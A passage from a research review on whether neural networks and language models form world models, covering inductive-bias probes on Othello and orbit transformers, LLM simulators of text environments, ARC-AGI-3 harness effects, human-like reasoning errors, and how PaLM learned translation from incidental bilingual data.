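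If a learner registers only whether the walker is at position 1, it has to give positions 2 and 3 the same answer, whatever their labels. Its R-IB is still 1. We can treat the three pairs of different positions as equally likely. The learner's answers differ half the time for 1 and 2, half the time for 1 and 3, and never for 2 and 3, so its D-IB is (1/2 + 1/2 + 0)/3 = 1/3.

The paper's tables show both scores rescaled so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. On the line, 2 × R-IB − 1 and 2 × D-IB give this scale.

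| Learner | R-IB | D-IB | Rescaled R-IB | Rescaled D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracks the position | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| Merges positions 2 and 3 | 1 | 1/3 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Gives one answer to everything | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Flips a coin for each sequence | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |

Either score alone is easy to achieve. A learner that ignores its input gets a perfect R-IB, and one that answers at random gets a perfect D-IB.

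Vafa and colleagues ran this test on networks trained on lines of two to five positions. With five positions, every network's top prediction was always a legal move, but the transformer's rescaled scores were 0.483 for R-IB and 0.677 for D-IB, while an LSTM, a kind of recurrent network, scored 0.782 and 0.921. The transformer did worse than the other designs at every line length, perhaps because it has less need to keep a running summary.

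### Othello boards that allow the same moves

The Othello experiment compared networks that had learned to predict moves with networks that began fine-tuning from random weights. Two games that reach the same board usually contain the same moves in a different order, so a model could score highly by recognising reorderings. To prevent this, the test used 210 openings that were all reorderings of the same ten moves.

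| Design | R-IB, untrained | R-IB, trained on games | D-IB, untrained | D-IB, trained on games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.228 | 0.632 | 0.990 | 0.797 |
| LSTM | 0.438 | 0.563 | 0.681 | 0.610 |
| Transformer | 0.708 | 0.703 | 0.843 | 0.624 |
| Mamba | 0.303 | 0.682 | 0.929 | 0.728 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.468 | 0.653 | 0.896 | 0.694 |

Training on games raised R-IB in every design except the transformer and lowered D-IB in all five. The untrained RNN's D-IB of 0.990 is not a sign of good performance, because its answers resembled random guesses. Still, none of the networks scored close to 1 on both measures, as a network that had organised its knowledge around the board should.

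Vafa and colleagues suspected that the networks were grouping boards by which moves were legal next, so they calculated D-IB separately for pairs of different boards with the same legal moves and pairs with different legal moves. The transformer scored 0.458 on the first kind of pair and 0.625 on the second. The first score was also lower in the other four designs. When the researchers fine-tuned networks to reproduce the whole board, many of the wrong boards the networks produced still had the right set of legal moves. The grouping is only a tendency, because a network that completely merged boards with the same legal moves would have scored 0 on the first kind of pair.

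These results are compatible with the evidence that Othello-GPT represents the board and uses it. A network can represent the board along with other information, such as the order of the moves, and fine-tuning on 100 examples may draw on any of it. A low R-IB shows that the board does not control what the network learns from a few examples, but a network can represent the board without meeting that stronger requirement. The scores also depend on the number of examples. As that number rose from 10 to 500, the transformer's R-IB fell from 0.862 to 0.578 and its D-IB rose from 0.363 to 0.853.

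Random labels are also a strange task because they are unrelated to what is on the board. Training on games helped a great deal on more natural tasks. The pretrained transformer was 95.6% accurate at identifying which colour had more discs, compared with 75.4% for one that started from random weights. It was also better at identifying whether Black had more discs in the top or bottom half of the board (96.5% against 85.5%).

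The paper reports correlations of 0.46 to 0.97, without their signs, between transfer performance and the ratio R-IB/(1 − D-IB), and the researchers conclude that models with better scores transfer better. But recomputing the correlations from the printed tables gives about the same sizes and shows that networks with a higher ratio transferred worse, largely because the untrained RNN has a ratio of about 23 and the poorest results. The correlations therefore give no reason to expect a network with good scores to transfer well.

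### Accurate orbits and false laws of gravity

The best-known experiment in the 2025 paper tests whether a network can go from predicting orbits, as Kepler did, to learning Newtonian mechanics. The researchers simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets, and recorded the planets' positions at regular intervals. They trained a transformer with 109 million weights on the resulting 20 billion tokens. Its predicted positions in new systems had an R² above 0.9999. Even 100 steps ahead, its mean squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming that the planet had not moved.

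In Newtonian mechanics, the state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The researchers fine-tuned copies of the transformer on small datasets whose outputs were simple functions of this state, then compared their answers with those of an "oracle" that received the state directly. The transformer often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states and different answers for orbits in similar states.

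They then had the transformer predict the force on each planet, which follows from the state by Newton's law, F = Gm₁m₂/r². After fine-tuning on the true forces at 1% of the points in our solar system's orbits, the transformer predicted the rest badly. In a larger test, the researchers fine-tuned it on the size of the force in thousands of systems. They then ran a symbolic regression, a program that searches for a formula to fit data, on five samples of its predictions. The program found a different false law for each sample, including F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)) and F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). The same program recovered Newton's law from all five samples of the oracle's predictions.

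A formula search always returns a formula, and when the predictions are poor, it will probably fit accidents of each sample. The odd formulas aren't five theories inside the transformer. The oracle also had an advantage because it received the masses. A planet's own mass hardly affects its orbit, so no model can infer it from the positions. The fine-tuning data partly made up for this by including two true forces from each test orbit.

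The test on our solar system is firmer evidence. The transformer failed there even though the researchers scaled the forces so that the largest in each orbit was 1, which removes the masses and leaves only the planet's direction and distance from the Sun.

A smaller test used three general language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received 450 positions of a planet and the size of the force at ten of them, and had to predict its size at the rest. Most predictions were poor. The models' training text had surely covered Newton's law, but the prompt didn't label the numbers as forces, so the models first had to recognise the problem.

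### When the forces appear

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the transformer's failure to three features of its training. The first was how the coordinates were turned into tokens. Vafa's group had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each with its own token, and given every token a random starting vector, so at the start of training neighbouring bins were no more alike than bins at opposite ends of the solar system. When Liu and colleagues examined the released model, they could read the coordinates from its token vectors with an R² of only about 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clusters. A network that represents distance this poorly can hardly compute a force that depends on it.

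In small experiments on waves, they found that the error of the learned map followed a rule, with V as the number of bins and D as the number of training tokens:

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15

Doubling the number of bins requires about 2.2 times as much data to keep the map equally good. Using fewer bins helps, and so does giving the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers.

Vafa's group had tried representing positions as ordinary numbers instead of tokens and got worse predictions. Liu and colleagues explain that small errors build up when a network feeds its own predictions back in, until the predicted planet falls into the sun or flies off to infinity. They added random noise to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to recover from slightly wrong inputs. With a moderate amount of noise, ordinary numbers gave better predictions than tokens at every amount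 of data they tried.

The network still didn't represent forces precisely. That depended on the context length, the number of past positions it could use. Newton's laws need only two. Over a short time step Δt, with a star of mass M at the origin, they give approximately

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) − (Δt)² GM r(t)/|r(t)|³

Here r(t) is the planet's position, and the last term comes from the gravitational force. A network given only two positions has to compute something like this term, while one given a hundred can fit a curve through them and extend it.

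Linear probes found the corresponding difference. With a context of 100, they recovered the ellipse's dimensions and orientation with an R² of about 0.998 and the forces with about 0.9. With a context of 2, they recovered the forces with about 0.999 and the ellipse with about 0.9. The longer context still gave better predictions, because a curve through many points is less sensitive to noise. A developer who chose the network with the lower prediction error would therefore have chosen the one that encoded Kepler's ellipse more accurately than Newton's forces.

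The reply shows that the original failure was not a limit of transformers in general, but it doesn't show that the repaired network would pass the original tests. Liu and colleagues used a simpler world with one planet, a fixed star of constant mass and a single time step. They relied on probes, choosing the best layer for each quantity. They didn't intervene on the forces or fine-tune the network on small new tasks, although a quantity that a linear probe reads so precisely should be easy to learn from a few examples.

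### Is Kepler's geometry a world model?

Kepler's description is a world model of this simplified world by the definition based on a state space. If the star's mass is known, a planet's position and velocity determine its ellipse, and the ellipse, the planet's place on it and its direction of travel determine its velocity. Kepler's description and Newton's therefore group the possible histories in the same way, and either is enough for a network to predict the orbit.

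Newtonian and Keplerian descriptions of an orbit make different quantities easy to compute. Force is a simple function of position, but a complicated function of an ellipse's dimensions and orientation. In the three-position line version of the inductive bias probe, how a network encodes the positions doesn't matter as long as it groups the sequences correctly. But the orbit version used linear functions of the Newtonian state, so a network with a perfect Keplerian description could still do badly. A network may score poorly there because its coordinates don't suit the new task, even if it has discarded no information.

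If a second star appears or a rocket fires its engine, the orbit is no longer an ellipse and Kepler's description stops applying, but Newton's can be extended by adding another force. For this reason Liu and colleagues argue that accurate prediction is necessary for a world model but not sufficient, and they speculate that only networks that learn the mechanism will cope with radically new cases. They haven't tested this. Their two-position network computes the pull of one star at one fixed point, and it might do as badly as the Keplerian one if a second star appeared.

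Whether a network "has" a world model thus depends partly on the tasks in question. Kepler's geometry is enough to predict the next position of an undisturbed planet, and is the better choice when the data are noisy, but it isn't enough to work out what would happen after a change to the solar system.

### Counting pulleys

Cognitive psychologists have long used pulley problems to study how people reason about machines. Robertson and Wolff (2025), in *LLM world models are mental*, adapted these problems for language models. The models had to estimate a pulley system's mechanical advantage, the factor by which it reduces the force needed to lift a load. They received the drawings as code in TikZ, a language for making diagrams, rather than as images, which made it less likely that the same problems had appeared in their training data.

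In the first experiment, four models from the GPT-4 and Claude 3 generation estimated the mechanical advantage of 810 systems, with true values from 1 to 5. They were right 23% to 26% of the time, barely above the 20% expected by chance. Their estimates rose with the number of pulleys and were largely unaffected by irrelevant details such as the height of the ceiling. Once the researchers controlled for the number of pulleys and other features, the true answer helped predict only GPT-4o's estimates. Counting pulleys is a typical heuristic. Systems with more pulleys often have a greater mechanical advantage, but some pulleys only redirect the rope and add none.

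The second experiment paired each working system with one that had the same parts in random places. The models picked the working system 80.7% of the time, so they weren't relying only on the number of parts. But their explanations were often wrong. GPT-4 once said the working system had more pulleys, when both had three.

In the final experiment, the false systems looked properly connected but transferred no force to the load. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus averaged 50.8%, about chance level. GPT-4o alone reached 55.3%, but it didn't tend to solve the same pairs when the researchers swapped left and right, so its small advantage was probably luck. The two models could apparently tell a tidy drawing from a jumbled one without following how the rope transmits force.

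Tests with pictures raise similar doubts. According to *Probing Mechanical Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models* (2024), very large models did well on pulleys but had more trouble with gears and liquids, although people use mental simulation for all three. The paper suggests that the models may have found shortcuts for the pulley problems. Developers have since replaced the models tested in both studies, so the studies' methods are now more useful than their scores.

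### Language models as simulators

The pulley tasks require one answer about a fixed scene, whereas a simulator has to keep track of a scene as someone acts in it. As Zhu points out, a record of actions and their results is a sequence, so next-token training on such records can teach a model both to choose actions and to predict their results.

*From Word to World* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested language models as simulators of text environments, including a household (ALFWorld), science experiments (SciWorld), adventure games (TextWorld) and an online shop (WebShop). The model received the history of actions and observations and had to produce the environment's next response. The researchers prompted some large models with three examples and fine-tuned a much smaller one, Qwen2.5-7B, on 40,000 recorded episodes per environment (70,000 for the shop).

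They also let AI agents carry out whole tasks inside the fine-tuned simulator, then replayed the agents' actions in the real environment. The consistency ratio is the success rate of these replays divided by the success rate of agents that worked in the real environment from the start.

| Environment | Exact predictions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with three examples | Exact predictions, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B | Average consistency ratio, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B |
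|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 77.0% | 99.9% | 0.96 |
| SciWorld | 73.1% | 98.6% | 0.91 |
| TextWorld | 49.1% | 70.6% | 0.92 |
| WebShop | 56.7% | 79.1% | 0.67 |

Fine-tuning may have helped partly by teaching models the environment's text format, since a prediction counted as correct only if it matched that text. TextWorld can describe the same state in several ways, so a model can have a low exact-match rate there and still have a high consistency ratio.

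The fine-tuned model could simulate households that were not in its training data. In ALFWorld, success rates in the simulation stayed close to those in the actual environment when the researchers changed the layout or introduced new kinds of room. The online shop was harder to simulate because the model had to invent search results. When the researchers began the simulation with real search results, the ratio for tasks carried out by GPT-4o rose from 0.56 to nearly 1.

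As in Manhattan, where random walks were better training data than shortest routes, the simulator's reliability depended on whose behaviour it was trained on. All the recorded episodes came from GPT-4o, and the simulator was often less reliable with weaker agents, whose odd actions led to situations that were rare in those episodes. In SciWorld, replacing the GPT-4o episodes with an equal number from four different agents raised the ratio for GPT-4o-mini, which was not among the four, from 0.49 to 0.81.

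Training to predict an environment's responses also carried over to acting in it. Agents that trained on prediction first had higher success rates after reinforcement learning in both ALFWorld and SciWorld.

Li and colleagues conclude that well-trained models maintain a "coherent latent state", meaning an internal record of the situation, but they tested only the models' outputs. In ALFWorld and SciWorld, the simulator also received a full description of the starting state, including things the agent couldn't yet see. It therefore had to update a written description correctly, which is easier than working out the hidden facts. The results show that a language model can serve as a world model in a well-defined environment, but not whether it does so with one compact set of rules or many local ones.

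### Unfamiliar games

The ARC Prize Foundation built its benchmark ARC-AGI-3 to test whether an AI system can form a model of something new. The benchmark consists of games without instructions, so a player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*). The games require exploring, turning observations into a model that predicts what will happen, setting goals, and planning (ARC Prize, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*).

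When the foundation released the benchmark in March 2026, the best score by a leading model was 0.50%. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% using the foundation's Standard harness, the software that connects a model to the game and determines what the model can carry over from one step to the next. Results on this harness are the fairest comparison between companies' models. The rise makes it hard to argue that such systems can only handle familiar tasks.

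The cause of the rise is less clear, because scores change so much with the harness. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the Standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model saves, while the Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's earlier reasoning and condenses long conversations. The same model scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% with this harness even with no reasoning effort, 34 points higher than it scored with the Standard harness at maximum effort.

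An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had shown the same sensitivity. On one game, no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that Sol solved all six levels once it could keep its reasoning and condense its history. The weights were the same in both set-ups, so the low score did not measure everything Sol could learn about a game.

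A system can also keep its model of the game outside the network. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* (2026) describes the winning open-source entry, in which a small language model turns the game's state into Python variables, then writes and runs code to decide what to do. Anyone can read those variables, and they may be the system's best record of the state. Notes can serve the same purpose in the Standard harness. A model that has written "the red key opens the red door" doesn't need to represent that rule internally between moves.

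A high score therefore shows that the model and its harness together can learn enough about a new game to win it. They might do this with a compact internal model, with written rules, or with many partial rules and a good memory of what has worked. To tell these apart, researchers could change one rule in a game the system has already solved, delete the notes about it, or edit the model's activations, and then see which later moves change.

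## Comparisons with human judgments and errors

A teacher who suspects two students of copying looks at their wrong answers. Suppose each student gets 80% of a set of four-option questions right, independently of the other. Both will be right on 64% of the questions, which shows only that they know the subject. Both will be wrong on 4%, and if they choose their wrong answers at random, they will pick the same one on a third of those questions. If they nearly always pick the same wrong answer, they have something in common besides knowledge of the subject.

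Researchers use the same logic to look for human-shaped priors in language models. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) points out that many tasks have one right answer and many wrong ones, so an accurate model's right answers will match people's however it finds them. Tests written for people can also exaggerate the resemblance, because they tend to bring out the mistakes people make and miss mistakes that only models make.

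Even a mistake shared by a model and people can have several causes. The model may have copied it from human writing, the model and people may process the problem in a similar way, or they may have adapted separately to the same demands, as sharks and dolphins separately evolved fins for swimming.

### Arguments with believable conclusions

People told that "all students read" and "some readers write essays" often conclude that some students write essays. This doesn't follow, because the readers who write essays might all be non-students. People are much less likely to make this mistake when "are professors" replaces "write essays", although the logic is identical. Psychologists call this a content effect, meaning that people reason more accurately when their knowledge of the world supports the logically correct answer.

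*Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022) compared people and five language models on newly written problems. Both were accurate on the easiest task, which used premises such as "puddles are bigger than seas", and content made no clear difference. Content strongly affected both when they judged whether syllogisms (arguments with two premises and a conclusion) were valid. People and models also tended to get the same syllogisms wrong, even among syllogisms of the same type.

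The hardest task was a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that a card with D on one side has 3 on the other. To check the rule, one has to turn over D and 7, but people often choose D and 3. They do better when the rule is familiar, such as a minimum drinking age. The models also did better with realistic rules, although the advantage was only marginally significant for two of the five. But the models made different mistakes from people. They were less likely to choose the two cards named in the rule, and more likely to choose a card like F, which can't break it.

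In *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025) examined what happens inside newer models. They tested ten models on syllogisms, with and without chain of thought (writing out reasoning before answering). The table shows accuracy for two of the models.

| Syllogism | Qwen2.5-32B, direct answer | Qwen2.5-32B, chain of thought | Qwen3-14B, direct answer | Qwen3-14B, chain of thought |
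|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable conclusion | 100.0% | 98.7% | 97.3% | 95.3% |
| Valid, unbelievable conclusion | 60.9% | 93.1% | 60.9% | 92.5% |
| Invalid, believable conclusion | 67.5% | 86.6% | 90.8% | 99.1% |
| Invalid, unbelievable conclusion | 98.0% | 100.0% | 97.1% | 99.9% |

The content effect here is the average advantage when belief and logic agree. For Qwen2.5's direct answers, this is [(100.0 − 60.9) + (98.0 − 67.5)] / 2, or about 35 percentage points. Chain of thought reduced it to under 10 points, and reduced Qwen3's content effect from 21 points to under 2.

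Bertolazzi and colleagues found a direction for validity by subtracting the average activations before the answer "invalid" from those before "valid". They found a direction for truth in the same way, using single statements that the model judged true or false. The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.48 to 0.64, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. Directions for two control concepts were much less similar to the validity direction. In some late layers, adding or subtracting the truth direction reversed most of the models' judgments about validity, and the validity direction did the same to judgments about truth. These models therefore use overlapping signals for validity and truth.

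Chain of thought greatly reduced the content effect but left the two directions about as similar as before, so written reasoning may reduce the effect without removing the overlap. It also does not reliably prevent biased answers. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that chains of thought frequently ended in the same biased answer, with steps that appeared to justify it, although the prompt had told the models to ignore plausibility.

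### Errors that follow the probability of the text

McCoy's group started from the training objective instead of human psychology. They predicted that a model trained to predict the next token would be more accurate when the right answer is probable text, even in tasks where probability shouldn't matter.

One task was to decode a cipher that shifts every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a probable sentence and 13% when it was an improbable string of words. It reversed lists of words with 97% accuracy when the result was a probable sentence and 53% when it was not. The models also counted to 100 more accurately than to some smaller but less common numbers, such as 59.

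Performance also depended on how common the task was. GPT-4 was better at multiplying by 9/5 and adding 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, than at multiplying by 7/5 and adding 31. It did even better on the first calculation when the prompt mentioned temperature.

We can understand many of these errors as a rough calculation combined with a strong prior about which text is likely. If a cipher decodes to "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?" and the model's calculation leaves the last letter uncertain, the model will tend to write "own". McCoy and colleagues suspect that people would make this mistake too. But they expect that someone who can undo a shift of 13 letters could undo a shift of 12 about as well, whereas GPT-4 did much better with 13, which is far more common online. They didn't test people on these problems, so this contrast with human errors is plausible but unproven.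 If they are right, a prior learned from human writing can lead to mistakes that people wouldn't make.

A year later, much of the same group tested an early version of OpenAI's o1, a model trained with reinforcement learning to produce a long chain of thought. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) found that o1 did almost equally well on common and rare versions of the original tasks. The difference returned when they made the tasks harder. For example, when every word in a list began with "i", o1 was better at sorting the list in alphabetical order than in reverse. It formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 100% accuracy and from the second letters with 99.9%, but it used far more tokens for the second letters.

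The probability of the answer still had a large effect on o1, whose accuracy on ciphers ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. OpenAI's later, stronger models may make too few mistakes on these tasks to show the pattern in their accuracy, but it might still appear in the number of tokens they use.

*Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026) compared people's and models' judgments about how likely various conclusions were. Models tended to write longer chains of thought on problems where people's answers were more uncertain, with a correlation of up to 0.50. The correlation between chain length and people's response times was never above 0.25. Even when pooled, the models' answers matched the distribution of human answers less closely than other people's answers did.

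### Soup, stoves and compass directions

In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) compared the answers of 142 people and 46 language models to problems about everyday cause and effect, which most people encounter more often than syllogisms or letter ciphers. They wrote 433 problems, each with two possible answers. Some asked for the outcome of an event and others for its cause.

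People chose the intended answer 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They were 92% accurate when an action changed an object's state, as when someone fills an empty cup, but only 58% accurate on compass directions to nearby objects. If a painting is north of Ali and he turns around, it is still north of him, but many people said it was now south. They did better, at 64%, when the object was a distant city.

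The researchers sorted the problems into 11 categories and two question types, then averaged the results within each of the 22 combinations. Human accuracy correlated most closely, at 0.89, with how strongly Google's open model gemma-4-12b favoured the right answers, although the model's own accuracy was only 61%. Averaging removes much of the variation between problems, and the match on individual problems within a category was only moderate. But the match held broadly across the open models, even after the researchers controlled for how common or predictable the wording was. The resemblance therefore involves more than the simple effects of text probability that McCoy's group studied.

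In one set of problems, Ali turns on a stove, and the question is how the temperature of some soup changes. When the soup was on the stove, people and models agreed that it got warmer. When it was on the table, the intended answer was that it got colder, but people and models often still chose "warmer". People did well on the reverse question. When they read that the soup got colder after Ali turned on the stove, they could tell that it must have been on the table.

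In a follow-up, the researchers changed only the food. When coffee was on the table, 79% of people gave the intended answer, compared with fewer than 1% when it was stew.

A score below 1% on a question with two options can't come from guessing. Nearly everyone chose the other answer, perhaps because readers assume that a stove appears in a story for a reason, and people heat stew on stoves. That would be a reasonable assumption and might not show any confusion about heat. Studdiford and Lupyan acknowledge that their problems are somewhat ambiguous, but a reader applying an abstract rule about tables and stoves should still treat coffee and stew alike.

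The researchers also checked whether the mistakes came from inattention. A second group of 70 people answered the questions and later repeated the ones they had missed. (The methods section gives 49 people, apparently a figure left over from an earlier version.) People's scores on the two rounds had a correlation of 0.60, and the odds of getting a question wrong were 3.84 times as high if the person had missed it the first time. The paper doesn't explain how the researchers estimated that ratio if participants repeated only questions they had missed. Even without it, random clicking is an unlikely explanation, because many participants wrote justifications for their wrong answers.

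DeepSeek-R1 got 90% of the answers right and GPT-5.2 got 87%, but both predicted human accuracy less well than weaker models did. This is partly unavoidable, because a model that makes few mistakes can't make many of the mistakes that people make. DeepSeek-R1 still tended to write longer chains of thought on the problems that people found harder.

### Which parts of the model produce the match?

Studdiford and Lupyan then looked for the parts of the models responsible for the resemblance. They call these parts "neurons", but they studied attention heads. They made two kinds of change to each problem. Replacing "north" with "south" changes the right answer, while replacing "painting" with "mountain" doesn't. They then ran the original problem again, giving one head the activations it had produced on the changed version, and measured

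Δ = LD(original) − LD(original with the replaced head)

where LD is the model's score for the right answer minus its score for the wrong one. A head is content-sensitive if changes like "mountain" produce a larger average Δ than changes like "south", and abstraction-sensitive if the reverse is true.

The models had both content-sensitive and abstraction-sensitive heads. The activations of the content-sensitive heads better predicted which problems people would get right. Setting the outputs of content-sensitive heads to zero reduced the match with people more than zeroing the same number of random heads, while zeroing abstraction-sensitive heads reduced it less than zeroing random heads. Results from 15 models, including gemma-4-12b, showed the same pattern.

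These interventions are good evidence that the match depends on heads that carry content, but weaker evidence that the human-like answers come from pattern matching rather than from reasoning with an abstract model. The content-sensitive heads tend to be in earlier layers, so removing them may disrupt more of the later computation, and the random heads used for comparison were not matched by layer. Removing the content-sensitive heads also reduced the models' accuracy more than removing the random ones did, so the answers may have become less human-like partly because of general damage. And any system that treats coffee and stew differently, including one that reasons with an abstract model, needs some part that registers the difference.

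Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that people and models both rely heavily on pattern matching in everyday causal reasoning. They don't claim that either lacks abstract world models, and they note that people can recognize their mistake about the painting on reflection. The study's evidence about mechanisms comes entirely from the models, because the researchers couldn't disable parts of participants' brains as they could with the models.

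### A model trained on human choices

In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a language model to behave like people, using Psych-101, a dataset of more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. The resulting model predicted the choices of people left out of the training data better than existing cognitive models did. It also predicted choices well when the researchers changed a task's cover story or structure, or tested it on a new kind of task.

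Predicting new participants in a familiar experiment may require little more than knowing what people usually do in it. Centaur's results on the altered and new tasks are better evidence that it learned patterns in human behavior that apply across experiments.

Critics dispute whether this makes Centaur a model of cognition. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur proposes no mechanisms of human thought and could probably fit any behavioral data with enough statistical regularity, including data that didn't come from humans. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) objects that matching people's outputs doesn't show that a system thinks as they do. Both criticisms apply to the claim that Centaur explains thinking, not to the accuracy of its predictions, so a psychologist could still use it to try out an experiment before recruiting participants.

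Centaur doesn't explain why ordinary language models resemble people, because its developers trained it on the behavior it was meant to match. It shows that training on records of human choices can produce a close resemblance in behavior, so such a resemblance is poor evidence of a shared mechanism.

### Comparing concepts

Researchers can also compare how people and models understand a single word. In many categories, people see some members as more typical than others. For example, a robin seems a more typical bird than a penguin. Lampinen and colleagues cite earlier studies in which language models reproduced such typicality effects.

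People do this even when a category has an exact definition. Studdiford and Lupyan describe earlier experiments in which people who knew the rule for even numbers sometimes called 798 odd. Many who classified it correctly still said it was "less even" than 400. A model with graded concepts may therefore also know an exact rule.

*Testing Causal Models of Word Meaning in GPT-3 and -4* (2023) went beyond typicality, using materials from an earlier psychology experiment on words for artefacts, such as "mop". According to the theory behind that experiment, people understand such words through causal links between an object's form, use and history. The study found evidence of this structure in GPT-4's judgments but not in GPT-3's. Both models had learned from a great deal of human text, so such training doesn't guarantee a human-like concept. Because the study relied on the models' answers, it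 can't show how GPT-4 represents a mop internally.

### Language models as cultural technology

Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) argue in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* that it is a mistake to compare models with individual people. They instead compare large models to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which let people use information that others have gathered. A market price, for example, summarises what many buyers and sellers know but leaves out most of the detail. In their view, a language model summarises human culture in a similarly incomplete way, and can also rearrange it. Someone who asks a chatbot for a cover letter draws on the work of thousands of earlier applicants and of the people who rated the model's answers during post-training.

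This view explains why a model might share human mistakes without having a human mind. It also predicts that models will be most accurate in situations common in their training data and least accurate in rare ones, which fits the results on ciphers and counting. *AI as Social Technology*, a later essay, restates the view and calls it a category error to think of large models as self-motivated agents in the making.

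The claim about what such models can't do is harder to defend. Farrell and colleagues argued in March 2025 that people can build new models of a changing world and revise them, that AI systems were still very far from this ability, and that scaling up large models would not turn them into intelligent agents. GPT-6 Astra's scores on unfamiliar games in September 2026 are evidence that at least some systems have come much closer, although the software around the model contributed to those scores. A technology for passing on culture can also contain a world model, as an atlas does.

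### Copying, shared mechanism or shared demands?

Word-for-word copying can't explain most of these results, because the researchers wrote new problems. A model could still have copied a general habit of reasoning, as Lampinen and colleagues suggest. That is most plausible for mistakes people often make in writing, such as misspellings and popular misconceptions, and less plausible for the painting, since few people write that a painting moved south when someone turned around.

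A model can also resemble people by copying them, without using the same mechanism. For example, Claude said it carried the 1 in a sum, as a person would explain it, but it had done the calculation another way.

Whether people and models share a mechanism depends on how strictly "shared" is defined. Content influences both human and model judgments that should depend only on structure, and interventions on models have traced this influence to particular directions and attention heads. There is little evidence that people and models reach these judgments through the same steps, and their different mistakes on Wason's card selection task suggest that they don't, at least on that task.

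Shared demands can explain more than they might seem to. Suppose a reasoner's logical check is right 80% of the time, and valid and invalid arguments are equally common. Suppose also that 90% of valid arguments have believable conclusions, compared with 50% of invalid ones. The best judgment then combines both clues:

odds of valid = (odds from the logical check) × (odds from believability)

If the check returns "valid", the odds that the argument is valid are 0.8/0.2, or 4 to 1. An unbelievable conclusion multiplies these odds by 0.1/0.5, which gives 0.8 to 1, so the reasoner should reject the argument despite the check. A believable conclusion multiplies them by 0.9/0.5, which gives 7.2 to 1. This reasoner shows a strong content effect without copying anyone, because believability is a useful clue to validity in the arguments it usually meets.

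If the check becomes 99% reliable, the odds for the unbelievable conclusion rise to about 20 to 1, and the reasoner accepts the argument. This would explain why chain of thought can nearly eliminate the content effect while the directions for validity and truth stay similar. The model still has both clues, but the logical one is much stronger. It would also explain why more accurate models resemble people less, since they depend less on the clues that mislead people.

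Bertolazzi and colleagues suspect, but haven't tested, that the training data has the property this example assumes. They suggest that in most texts containing logical arguments, the valid ones also have true premises, so the data contains few valid arguments for false conclusions.

Copying and shared demands are hard to separate in existing models because both depend on human text. Lampinen and colleagues propose changing the training data to see which of its features produce the content effect. For example, researchers could train one model on text without faulty human arguments, and another on text with many added valid arguments that have false premises. If models copy the effect, the first change should weaken it. If they learn it because believability is a useful clue, the effect should survive the first change and weaken after the second.

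## Abilities traced to the training data

Researchers can trace an ability to the training data in two ways. They can change the data, as Lampinen's group proposes, and retrain a model, or they can search the existing data for documents that support the ability. A search works for a finished model of any size, but a document that looks relevant may have had no effect. Retraining shows cause and effect, but it takes so much computation that researchers usually do it with far smaller models, which may not learn in the same way.

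### Translation by accident

Google's PaLM, a language model with 540 billion weights, could translate although its developers had not deliberately included translations in its training data. Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023), in *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, used both methods to find out why. They ran a language tagger over the training data and picked out the passages that mixed English with one of 44 other languages, which made up 1.4% of the total. They then searched each of these passages for matching sentences, using a network that gives a sentence and its translation similar vectors. They found more than 30 million translated pairs, in 0.34% of all passages.

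The researchers call this "incidental bilingualism". In a sample of 100 English–French passages, about a quarter were unrelated texts that happened to share a web page, and only a fifth contained ordinary translations. But the translation pairs in PaLM's training data were good enough to learn from. A conventional translation system trained on 3.3 million of the French–English pairs scored 37.3 on BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation, compared with 38.1 when trained on the same number of pairs from a standard collection.

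The data also contained examples of how to prompt for translations. Some pairs had labels in English, such as "French:", and others had labels in the language itself, such as "Français:". Using the second kind of label in prompts greatly improved PaLM's translations out of English, mostly because PaLM wrote in the right language 97% of the time instead of 69%.

None of this proves that PaLM learned to translate from these pairs, so the researchers trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights on samples of the same data, removing one kind of text after another and replacing it with text that remained. The table shows BLEU scores for translating French, German, Spanish and Italian into English, with no examples in the prompt.

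| Training data | 1 billion weights | 8 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Full mixture | 12.5 | 24.0 |
| Without translated pairs | 5.1 | 22.2 |
| Without any bilingual passages | 3.9 | 22.4 |
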